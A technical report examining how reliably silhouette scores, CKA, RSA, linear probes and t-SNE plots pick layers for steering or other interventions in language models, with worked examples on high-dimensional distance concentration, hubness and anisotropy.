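# How far geometric clustering diagnostics can be trusted for choosing where to intervene in a neural network

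## The five diagnostics and the choice they are used to make

A neural network such as a large language model processes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Geometric clustering diagnostics are numbers and plots that summarise which hidden states for a set of inputs are close together at a given layer, which are far apart, and whether the groups match some property of the inputs, such as topic or language. The five in common use are silhouette scores, centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA), the accuracy of linear probes, and t-SNE plots.

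Researchers mostly use these diagnostics to describe what networks learn, but some also use them to choose where to intervene. Changing a network's behaviour from the inside requires picking a layer, and a layer where inputs group neatly by meaning seems like the natural choice.

### Interventions, and why people avoid sweeping the layers

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, what an early layer writes tends to stay until a later layer cancels it. An intervention changes the hidden states partway through this process or attaches something to them, and the layer where this happens is the intervention site.

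The simplest way to control behaviour is steering. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe the standard recipe. Collect N prompts, each with one response that shows a behaviour (flattery, say) and one that does not. Record the hidden states h⁺ and h⁻ for the two responses at a chosen layer, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [h⁺(i) − h⁻(i)]

This is the difference-in-means vector v. While the model runs on new input, the intervention replaces the hidden state h at that layer with h + αv. A positive strength α pushes the model toward the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away.

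Activation patching is more a method of diagnosis than of control. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves a hidden state, then runs it on a second prompt, replacing the hidden state at the same layer with the saved one. If the output shifts toward the answer to the first prompt, the saved state held information that later layers use. A third option is to train a small extra module that takes one layer's hidden states as input and feeds a signal back into the model's response.

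The dependable way to choose a layer is a full sweep, which means trying every layer and measuring the effect, but this takes many runs. Hundia and colleagues swept 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model, and 1,650 runs across their five behaviours and three models. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that each trial takes more computation in open-ended text, because the model has to generate many responses and a second model has to grade them. They also found that the best layer depends on the concept, so the best layer for one behaviour is a poor guide to the best layer for another. *Where to Steer* (2026) accordingly repeats the sweep for every target behaviour. If the intervention is a trained module, each candidate layer would require its own training run.

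Guessing the layer also makes failures hard to interpret. If an experimenter uses one fixed layer for all concepts and steering fails, the cause may be the concept or only the layer, and Robertson and colleagues argue that published evaluations often confuse the two. A diagnostic that ranked layers correctly would remove most of the work of finding a good one, because a single pass of the model over a few hundred prompts yields the hidden states at every layer, with no need to generate or grade text.

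### The same questions in several languages

A popular way to test for meaning apart from surface form (the wording, language or script of an input) is to translate each of Q questions into M languages and record one hidden state per prompt at every layer. The Q × M points at each layer are then grouped in two ways, by question (the query partition) and by language (the language partition).

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, turn this into a selection rule. With S for the average silhouette score of a partition at layer l, they take

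best layer = argmax over l of [S(query partition) − S(language partition)]

that is, the layer where the query silhouette minus the language silhouette is largest, and there they attach a small module trained to recognise harmful requests.

Anyone using the rule still has to make some decisions. A prompt has many tokens, so "one hidden state per prompt" can mean either the state at a particular token, usually the last, or an average over several. The silhouette also requires a distance measure, and Euclidean distance is only one option. The query partition is a slightly imprecise proxy for meaning, because translations of a question share more than their meaning. Names, numerals and loanwords often survive translation, and long questions stay long, so a layer that tracked only those features would still score somewhat well on this partition.

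### The silhouette score

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, devised the score to check groupings that a clustering algorithm had proposed. For a point i, let a(i) be its mean distance to the other members of its own group. Compute its mean distance to the members of each other group in turn, and let b(i) be the smallest of these means. Then

s(i) = [b(i) − a(i)] / max{a(i), b(i)}

The value s(i) ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other, a value near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative value means some other group is closer. A point alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The score for a partition is the average of s(i) over all points.

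A four-point example illustrates the selection rule. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with question A at (0,0) in English and (1,0) in Swahili, and question B at (0,3) in English and (1,3) in Swahili. When the points are grouped by question, the English version of A is at distance 1 from the Swahili version, so a = 1. It is at distances 3 and √10 ≈ 3.16 from the two versions of B, so b ≈ 3.08 and s ≈ 2.08/3.08 ≈ 0.68. When the points are grouped by language, the English version of A is at distance 3 from the English version of B, so a = 3. It is at distances 1 and 3.16 from the Swahili points, so b ≈ 2.08 and s ≈ −0.92/3 ≈ −0.31. The four points form a rectangle, so they all have the same values, and the gap between the question and language scores is about 0.98.

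Now slide the two Swahili points sideways, to (10,0) and (10,3), and leave everything else alone.

| Layout | Partition | a | b | Silhouette | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili at distance 1 | by question | 1 | 3.08 | 0.68 | |
| | by language | 3 | 2.08 | −0.31 | 0.98 |
| Swahili at distance 10 | by question | 10 | 6.72 | −0.33 | |
| | by language | 3 | 10.22 | 0.71 | −1.03 |

The rule now gives the opposite result, even though the second coordinate still separates question A from question B perfectly in both languages. The gap measures whether question or language accounts for more distance, not whether meaning can be read from the layer independently of language, which is possible in both layouts.

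The two halves of the rule are not symmetrical. In an ideal layer organised by meaning, where all translations of a question fall on one point and all questions are equally far apart, the query silhouette is 1. The language silhouette is −1/Q, where Q is the number of questions, so it is −0.5 with two questions and −0.01 with a hundred. At the layers the rule is meant to find, a realistic prompt set therefore leaves the language term close to zero, and the query term almost entirely determines the choice of layer. The query term depends on b(i), which is a minimum over all the other questions, so a few near-paraphrases in the prompt set can lower it at every layer.

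Multiplying all distances by a constant does not change the silhouette score, which helps when comparing layers whose hidden states differ in typical length. The score does depend on the shape of the clusters. Rousseeuw recommended it for compact, clearly separated clusters and noted that averages of this kind work best when the clusters are roughly spherical. Long parallel bands can score badly even with a clean gap between them. He also advised against taking a high average at face value, giving an example in which seven identical objects and one distant outlier average 0.88.

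Group sizes can also distort the average. Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, built four clusters of 100 points with a score of 0.623, then added 5,000 points to one well-separated cluster. The usual average over points rose by 41 per cent, while an average taken first within clusters and then across them stayed stable. In a complete set of translations, all groups within a partition are the same size, so this problem arises only when translations are missing.

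### RSA and CKA

The silhouette uses one set of points, while RSA and CKA compare two sets and need the same inputs in both. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, class both as methods for measuring how far two systems' representations agree in structure. In the translation test, the two "systems" are the English and Swahili hidden states at one layer.

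RSA comes from neuroscience, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set it out in three steps: obtain an activity pattern for each item, fill a table with the dissimilarity of every pair of items, and correlate that table with another one. A common dissimilarity is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns. In symbols, with D for a table and each pair of items counted once,

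RSA = corr(D of the English states, D of the Swahili states)

where corr is often Spearman's rank correlation. A high value means that questions far apart in English are also far apart in Swahili. The second table can equally come from a hypothesis, for example one with 0 for every pair of prompts that ask the same question and 1 for every other pair. Either way nobody has to work out which neuron in one system corresponds to which in the other.

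That convenience comes from discarding information. Rank correlation keeps only the order of the dissimilarities, so doubling the largest one has no effect. The correlation distance also ignores each pattern's average activation level. With Euclidean distances, a constant offset between two languages affects neither table, since each table holds only distances within one language. The sideways move that reversed the silhouette gap would therefore leave this version of RSA unchanged.

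CKA does much the same with dot products in place of distances. Put the English states in the rows of a matrix X and the Swahili states in the rows of Y, in the same question order, and subtract from each column its mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of products of matching entries in two tables, one of dot products between English states and one of dot products between Swahili states. CKA is 1 when the two tables match up to scale, and 0 when no direction in one set covaries with any direction in the other.

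Rotating or uniformly rescaling either cloud leaves CKA unchanged. A constant offset between languages also has no effect, because centring removes it. English and Swahili can therefore have a high CKA while occupying entirely separate regions, even regions at right angles to each other. A steering vector built from English prompts might then do little in Swahili.

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA also weights each pair of directions, one from X and one from Y, by the product of the variances along them. A distinction that lies along a direction with a hundredth of the leading variance in both languages therefore gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. They kept this dependence on scale because an index that is unchanged by every invertible linear map gives the same value for all representations with at least as many dimensions as examples. A few hundred prompts in a space of several thousand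 dimensions meet that condition.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts a label. For each class k it has a weight vector w(k) and a constant c(k), and it outputs the class with the highest score:

prediction = argmax over k of [w(k)·h + c(k)]

The diagnostic is the share of test examples the probe classifies correctly. In the translation test, an experimenter can train the probe on English prompts and test it on Swahili ones, which is harder than training and testing a separate probe in each language.

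A probe's accuracy does not measure the distances between points. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw ten imaginary geometries and show that the same two classes can be told apart in many quite different ones, including one in which all the items form a single cluster. A probe can therefore reach 100 per cent accuracy where the silhouette is close to zero. A probe for the question would be perfect on both layouts in the table above. Training accuracy is even less informative, because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, including random ones, when there are more dimensions than examples.

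*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses what a probe's accuracy should be compared with, since a figure such as 87.8 per cent can't be judged high or low without a baseline. Several groups found that probes could also decode a good deal of information from the hidden states of randomised networks, so the useful quantity is the margin over that baseline. Hewitt and Liang retrained probes on random labels, subtracted the accuracy they still achieved, and called the difference selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low, which is the main reason for preferring linear probes.

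Choosing a layer by accuracy can lead to the last one, where no later layer remains to act on a change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the technique for studying layers one by one, observed that linear separability rose steadily with depth, so the last layer would always have ranked first. The paper attributed this rise to training, which forces the classes to be separable at the last layer.

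### t-SNE plots

A t-SNE plot draws high-dimensional points on a flat map. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, begin by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. The probability that point i would pick j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x(i) − x(j)‖² / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−‖x(i) − x(k)‖² / 2σ(i)²)

with the sum over all points k other than i. Each point has its own width σ(i), which the algorithm adjusts until the perplexity, 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities in bits, reaches a value the user has set. Perplexity works as a smooth count of effective neighbours, and typical values run from 5 to 50. In a test with ten languages each prompt has nine translations, so a perplexity of 50 necessarily brings in prompts that ask something else.

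The algorithm averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points to get one value p(ij) per pair. On the map it computes a matching value q(ij), proportional to 1/(1 + squared map distance), and it moves the map points to minimise

C = Σ p(ij) log [p(ij) / q(ij)]

Close neighbours that end up far apart on the map have a large p and a small q, which adds a lot to the loss, while distant points that end up close together add little because their p is tiny. The map is therefore much better evidence of which points are neighbours than of how far apart the clusters are. Because every point gets its own σ(i), the map also mostly removes differences in density.

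The map also provides no score, so a researcher colours it by language, then by question, and judges by eye. The optimisation starts from random positions, so different runs give different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton thought it fairly harmless to run SNE, the method's predecessor, several times and keep the best map, because a visualisation is meant to reveal structure in the data at hand, not to generalise. That reasoning doesn't apply to choosing a layer from the map, because the choice has to generalise to every prompt the model will later receive.

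### Three claims behind one good score

People who find a good score at some layer tend to claim first that meaning organises the geometry there, then that the network uses that organisation to produce its output, and finally that intervening at that layer works better than intervening elsewhere. They often make all three claims within a paragraph.

Only the first is a claim about geometry, and the diagnostics bear on it directly. It still needs support from tests on data with known structure, repeated sampling of the prompts, and controls for features that correlate with meaning. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect truth but did badly on negated statements, probably because they had picked up something else that correlated with truth in the training sets.

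The second claim is causal. Belinkov considers it a main limitation of probing that a probe can show that a property is available in the hidden states, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. In work he reviews, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property was of no use for the task, and probes could still recover it. This is unsurprising in transformers, because information that an early layer writes to the residual stream can remain readable long after the last layer that uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

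Lovering and colleagues, whom Belinkov also cites, found that models tended to rely on properties that were easier to extract. Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that when items cluster in a representation, later processing can easily treat them as one category. I think both are reasons to try a well-clustered layer first. But showing that the model uses this structure requires changing the hidden states, for example by patching, and observing the output.

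The third claim is comparative, so settling it requires measurements at several layers. A patching effect at layer 15 shows that later layers use information from layer 15, but layer 12 or layer 20 may still respond better to steering. The answer can also depend on the intervention. An attached module could work well using information that the original network doesn't use, which would make the third claim true and the second false. This can't happen with steering, because an added vector works only through what the later layers do with it. Newer scores for comparing layers are more closely tied to the intervention. The discriminability index d′ that Hundia and colleagues use measures separation along the steering direction alone, and other scores rely on the logit lens, which applies the model's output projection to an earlier layer.

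*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate criteria to choose layers for detection and for steering. It selects the layer for detecting a behaviour by a detection metric. For steering, it adds a direction at each layer in turn and measures the causal effect on the output. It then takes the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect, because the effect was spread over several layers.

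## Theory: how high dimension distorts distances, neighbours and cluster scores

Silhouette scores, t-SNE and RSA all start from distances between hidden states. The worked examples so far had two dimensions, whereas the hidden states of a language model often have 4,096 or more. In that many dimensions, points drawn at random are almost equally far from one another, and a few of them are near neighbours of a large share of the rest. In language models, a handful of dimensions can also have values so large that the others barely affect the distances. How much these effects harm a cluster score depends on the data, and there is a respectable case that the harm is often small.

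### Distance concentration

The standard result comes from database research. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, asked when it makes sense to search for the data point nearest to a query. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, d the number of dimensions, and n the number of data points, which stays fixed while d grows. The query and the data points are independent draws. If, for some power p > 0,

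Var(D^p / E[D^p]) → 0 as d → ∞

then for every ε > 0

P[farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance] → 1

If the spread of the distances shrinks toward zero relative to their average, the nearest and farthest points end up at almost the same distance. This happens because each distance, divided by the average, converges to 1. With a fixed number of points, the smallest and largest of these values also converge to 1, and so does their ratio.

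Data with independent, identically distributed coordinates meet the condition, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives a simple derivation of how fast their distances concentrate. The squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, so the average distance grows like √d while its standard deviation stays roughly constant. The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, therefore falls like 1/√d. For Gaussian coordinates it is about 1/√(2d), which is 22 per cent at d = 10 and 1.1 per cent at d = 4,096.

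Distances can concentrate even when the coordinates aren't independent. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate correlates with every other. But points on a straight line don't meet the condition for concentration, however many coordinates describe them. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only about four times as far in 20.

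Scores built on distance ratios are affected most. For a point closer on average to its own group than to any other, the silhouette is 1 − a(i)/b(i), where a(i) is the point's mean distance to the rest of its group and b(i) is its mean distance to the nearest other group. Because both are averages of distances from the same point, their ratio can be no further from 1 than the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest. Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, conclude that under concentration the silhouette tends to 0 for any partition, correct or not. RSA with rank correlation doesn't use a distance ratio, but under concentration its ranks depend on differences so small that a little noise can change the order.

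A limit theorem is not very informative about any particular model, though. For uniform coordinates, Wang and Ye cite an explicit bound on the ratio of farthest to nearest distance. With 300 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the bound guarantees only that this ratio is below about 355, so a worked example is more informative.

### Two clouds that a probe separates and the silhouette misses

The following calculation is this report's own. Take two equally large Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ in every dimension and a distance δ between their centres. Two points from the same cloud differ by independent noise of variance 2σ² in each dimension, so their mean squared distance is 2σ²d. Two points from different clouds also have the offset between the centres, which adds δ². In high dimension nearly all distances lie close to the root of these means:

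a ≈ √(2σ²d)  and  b ≈ √(2σ²d + δ²)

Putting both into 1 − a/b gives

silhouette ≈ 1 − (1 + δ²/(2σ²d))^(−1/2)

The best linear classifier projects every point onto the line through the two centres and cuts halfway. Only the noise along that line can cause an error, so its accuracy is Φ(δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d does not appear. For δ = 6σ:

| Dimension d | Silhouette | Accuracy of the best linear classifier |
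|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 99.9% |
| 768 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.002 | 99.9% |

The same data can therefore have a silhouette near zero and high probe accuracy. The 99.9 per cent accuracy is for a classifier that already knows where the centres are. A classifier that estimates them from 100 training examples per cloud would still get about 95 per cent at d = 4,096, even though the silhouette is only 0.002.

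The formula also shows how a silhouette curve across layers can mislead. Suppose the two centres stay 6σ apart at every layer, but the noise fills 1,000 dimensions at most layers and only 100 at one middle layer. The silhouette rises almost ninefold at that layer, from 0.009 to 0.079, although the best classifier does equally well at every layer. A researcher might conclude that the middle layer encodes the distinction better, when it only has less unrelated variation. Subtracting the language silhouette from the query silhouette, as the LASA rule does, doesn't solve this, because added noise pulls both scores toward 0 and shrinks the gap between them.

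If the noise differs between directions, the total variance within a cloud replaces σ²d in the formula. The silhouette depends on that total, whereas the classifier's accuracy depends only on the noise in the directions that help tell the clouds apart.

Wang and Ye prove that a score that ranks partitions correctly within each of two embedding spaces can still fail to favour the better partition when one partition is scored in the first space and the other in the second, however much data there is. Their theorem does not apply exactly to choosing a layer, where the researcher keeps the partition and changes the space, but the same difficulty arises because the score depends on the space as well as the partition.

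### Hubs

Concentration has a side effect on neighbours. For a point x, let N_k(x) be the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k over all points is always k, but in high dimension a few points, the hubs, have far higher counts, and many others have counts at or near zero. The usual measure of hubness is the skewness of the counts,

skewness = E[(N_k − μ)³] / s³

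where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. Symmetric counts give 0, and a long tail of very popular points gives a large positive value. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and found a skewness of 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100, with k = 5.

Radovanović and colleagues explain hubs by their distance from the mean of the data. In high dimension nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the mean, but some are slightly closer by chance. A point closer to the mean is on average closer to every other point. This holds in any dimension, but they prove for normally distributed data that the advantage grows with dimension, while the other distances bunch together. A small advantage is then enough to put a point on many neighbour lists. In their simulations, the correlation between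 N_5 and distance from the mean went from −0.05 in 3 dimensions to −0.88 in 20. In clustered data, hubs tend to sit near the cluster centres.

Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs had lower silhouettes than randomly chosen points on several high-dimensional data sets, mainly because b(i) was small, since a hub is close to points in other clusters as well as its own. Points that appeared in very few neighbour lists also had low silhouettes, because they are far even from their own cluster.

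Trained text models have hubs too. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, studied Sentence-BERT models, which turn whole sentences into single vectors. Across four pretrained models, the skewness ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on newsgroup posts but was only about 2 on two other text collections, so hubness depends on the texts as well as the model. Some of the most persistent hubs were posts with no text.

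Nielsen and Hansen's best remedy combined two steps. The first replaces the values in each dimension with normally distributed ones in the same rank order, then scales every vector to length 1, so that lying closer to the centre gives a point little advantage. The second, mutual proximity, replaces the distance between two points with the probability that each is the other's nearest neighbour. On the newsgroup posts, the two steps reduced the skewness to about 2 and cut the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 7 to 9 per cent, for example from 31.8 to 28.9 per cent of posts. On the other two collections, which had little hubness, the error rate hardly changed. Nielsen and Hansen also concede that the first step reduces the influence of unusually large dimensions, so the improvement may not come entirely from reducing hubness. The *scikit-hubness* software (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer,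 2019) measures hubness and applies mutual proximity and similar methods.

Not every hub is a defect. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) examines how a language model predicts the next token by comparing the hidden state of the context with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The paper treats one minus the predicted probability as a distance and proves that this distance does not concentrate unless the predictions become uniform. All five models tested still had extreme hubness, with a skewness above 40, but the hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often good guesses. On one corpus, the model Pythia was right 39 per cent of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28 per cent when it was not.

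This doesn't help the geometric diagnostics, because they instead compare hidden states with one another. When Nielsen and colleagues compared the last-layer states of different contexts by Euclidean distance, they again found high hubness, but this time the hubs were neighbours of texts with unrelated meanings. They recommend hubness reduction for such comparisons.

Hubs affect t-SNE directly, because it builds its map from neighbour probabilities. A hub gets a high probability from points in many groups, so it ends up somewhere among them on the map. Hubs have just as much effect on scores that count how many of a prompt's nearest neighbours share its language. The silhouette averages over whole groups, which dilutes a single hub. But with ten translations per question, a hub still makes up a tenth of its group. Since b(i) is a minimum over groups, a question with a hub among its translations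 can become the "nearest other group" for many unrelated prompts. In RSA, a hub alters one row and one column of the dissimilarity table. CKA gives little weight to a hub near the overall mean, because centring leaves it with a short vector. Hubs affect a linear probe only if they fall near the boundary.

### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Two independent random vectors centred on zero are nearly at right angles in high dimension, but hidden states in language models often point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states, and values above 0.9 are common.

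Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the cosine similarity between tokens to a few "rogue dimensions" in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 dimensions per layer. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they averaged each term over 500,000 pairs of tokens to measure how much each dimension contributed. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99 per cent of the similarity. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

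Large values cause trouble mainly in dimensions that also vary a lot between tokens. A large constant value would do limited damage, because it would cancel out of every Euclidean distance and raise all cosines by similar amounts. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimension and measured how well the cosines in the remaining 767 predicted the original ones. The remaining cosines explained under 5 per cent of the variation at layer 11 of BERT and under 3 per cent at XLNet's last layer, but over 99 per cent in the embedding layer of both models. Euclidean distance gave similar conclusions. A distance-based score can therefore summarise the whole space at an early layer and little more than one dimension at a late one, which can make comparisons between layers seriously misleading.

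Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that affected predictions most. This is evidence against inferring that a network uses a geometric pattern just because the pattern exists, at least when the pattern comes from raw distances.

Those models are old, but the problem has not gone away. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 language models on parallel sentences in ten languages. They counted how many principal components, the directions of greatest variance, it takes to hold 98 per cent of the variance at the layer where one of their measures of sharing between languages peaked. These are some of their models:

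| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components holding 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Average cosine mostly reflects how far the whole cloud of points lies from the origin, and is a poor guide to whether a few directions determine the distances between points. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine, but one model's variance is almost all in two directions, while the other's is spread over thousands.

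For the translation test, the important finding is where the language information sits. Using probes, Holmström and colleagues found that language identity had largely moved out of the dominant directions and into the ones that variance-weighted measures discard or play down. At such a layer the language silhouette could be low, and the layer could look independent of language, while a probe could still read off the language with ease. CKA, which weights directions by their variance, ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models and showed no association with how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages. (Its usual estimator also has a bias when prompts are few, a separate matter.)

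Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, detects dominance by a few dimensions from the share of total variance in the dimension that varies most. He compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven data sets. Where the share was below 1 per cent, no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin. Above 1 per cent, the best alternative raised the correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average. These alternatives limit the influence of a few large values, as rank correlation between the two vectors does. Removing the top directions restored most of cosine's performance, but only on encoders that a few dimensions had dominated. As Parupudi notes, removal also deletes any other information in those directions, so this result does not conclusively show that their dominance caused cosine's poor performance.

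Strong anisotropy may also make cosine-based RSA tables unreliable. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared twelve models by correlating such tables. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with all eleven others, including its own instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes these low correlations to numerical noise dominating the base model's table. The uniformly low values make this explanation plausible, but a model that arranged emotions differently could produce the same pattern.

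### Standardising and whitening

The simplest remedy is to standardise, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

z(j) = [h(j) − mean(j)] / sd(j)

Standardising gives every dimension the same variance. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised their models' representations, cosine similarity followed human judgements of word similarity more closely. The later layers had appeared to represent words badly, but standardising showed that they had kept their quality. Someone choosing a layer by raw cosine similarity would have rejected them because of a few outsized dimensions.

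Standardising treats each dimension separately, so it misses a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many of them. Whitening deals with that by also removing the correlations:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − mean)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In an emotion-steering study that comes up again among the intervention experiments, whitening raised the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest group mean.

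If there are fewer prompts than dimensions and the covariance is estimated from those same prompts, full whitening within the space they span places every prompt at exactly the same distance from every other. The silhouette is then 0 for any partition at any layer. A few hundred prompts in a 4,096-dimensional space are far too few to avoid this, so researchers need to estimate the covariance from a much larger body of text or keep only a modest number of components.

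Even when done properly, both methods give weak, noisy directions as much weight as informative ones. This moves the data toward the two-cloud example at high d, where the silhouette is small regardless of the groups. A score may therefore drop after whitening because an artefact was removed or because noise was amplified. A probe trained on the same hidden states can help to tell which.

### Effective dimension and the reply

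A layer's width can overstate the d that matters for these effects, because real data often vary in far fewer directions than there are coordinates. When Beyer and colleagues generated points on a flat plane and described them with up to 100 coordinates, distances behaved as they would in one or two dimensions. They also noted that nearest neighbours remain meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one.

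The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is one measure of effective dimension, where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It equals d when all directions vary equally and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. For Gaussian data, the relative spread of distances is approximately 1/√(2 × participation ratio), which is the earlier rate with d replaced by the participation ratio. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, coordinate number i has variance 1/i. Distances do concentrate in the limit, but at 4,096 coordinates the participation ratio is only 48 and the relative spread is still about 10 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent if all coordinates had equal variance.

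Hubness also follows effective dimension. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness correlated at 0.62 with the number of coordinates and at 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension. When they shuffled the values within each column, which raises the intrinsic dimension by destroying the relations between columns, most of the high-dimensional sets developed much stronger hubs. In one set with 216 columns, skewness rose from 0.8 to 5.5.

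Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, goes further and argues that cluster scores mostly work well in high dimension. He tested 24 scores, including the silhouette, on data with five Gaussian clusters in 5 to 350 dimensions. For each score, he measured how clearly it distinguished the correct number of clusters from one more or one fewer. With well-separated clusters, 23 of the 24 scores kept or improved this sensitivity as the dimension rose. This measure suits his purpose because a score can fall for every number of clusters and still be highest at the correct one.

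Powell's result, however, depends on how he placed the clusters. He drew every coordinate of every cluster centre at random between −10 and 10, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Each added dimension therefore moved the centres further apart, and the squared distance δ² between them grew in proportion to d. As a result, d cancels in the two-cloud formula, and a typical pair of clusters has a silhouette of about 0.83 whether there are 5 dimensions or 5,000. Accuracy still improved with dimension when Powell made half of each cluster's coordinates irrelevant, but the other half kept adding separation. He did not test what happens when the amount of information stays fixed as the noise grows.

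Scattered noise points reduced accuracy more. When they made up 1 per cent of the data, only six of the 24 scores gave the right number of clusters more than 80 per cent of the time at every dimension, and the silhouette was not among them. At 10 per cent noise, accuracy for all of them fell below about 20 per cent, even in low dimension.

The two sides are describing different data. Powell is right when most dimensions help separate the groups and the task is to compare partitions within one space. Prompts on hundreds of unrelated topics probably come close to this, since they can differ in many directions at once. If the distinction lies in a few directions and the rest vary for other reasons, the pessimists are right. This is more likely for a single behaviour such as flattery, for which researchers typically seek one steering vector.

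Low effective dimension can also make cluster scores misleading. In Qwen3-8B, two components hold 98 per cent of the variance, so concentration is hardly a concern, but a raw Euclidean silhouette depends almost entirely on those two components. If they are unrelated to the grouping, the score will be near or below 0 even if the remaining directions separate the groups cleanly.

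## Tests with known answers: silhouette scores and t-SNE plots

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model has the best geometry, so a surprising score could be a discovery or an error. It is easier to tell which on data whose structure the experimenter already knows. Most such tests of silhouette scores and t-SNE come from biology and statistics, and one line of work in biology studies almost the same problem that arises with the translated prompts.

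### Cell types and batches

Single-cell studies measure gene activity in individual cells, often pooling cells from several donors, laboratories or experimental runs, each called a batch. Cells of one type can look different across batches for purely technical reasons, so integration software computes new vectors in which cells should group by type and not by batch. A common check computes two silhouette scores on the same vectors, one for cell type, which should be high, and one for batch, which should be near zero. The LASA rule follows this design, with questions in place of cell types and languages in place of batches.

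Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, conclude that neither score is reliable for judging integration. They found the batch version in 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone. This version usually averages 1 − |s(i)| within each cell type and then across types, so a score of 1 means perfect mixing.

The biologists use silhouette scores differently from how Rousseeuw originally did, and so does someone choosing a layer by silhouette. Both take their groups from labels instead of a clustering algorithm, so the groups can have any shape, and both compare scores across different sets of vectors instead of across groupings of one set.

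Rautenstrauch and Ohler built two-dimensional examples to show how silhouette scores can mislead. They generated clusters with various spreads and distances, and the scores differed even though the cell types were well separated in every version. When they distorted the clusters as a batch effect might, very different arrangements got identical scores. They also took several samples of a single cell type and moved some away from the rest, leaving each sample overlapping with at least one other. The batch score could still reach its maximum despite the large gap.

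They call this last failure the nearest-cluster issue. Because b(i) measures distance only to the nearest other group, a sample that overlaps with one other sample gets a silhouette near 0, however far away the remaining samples are.

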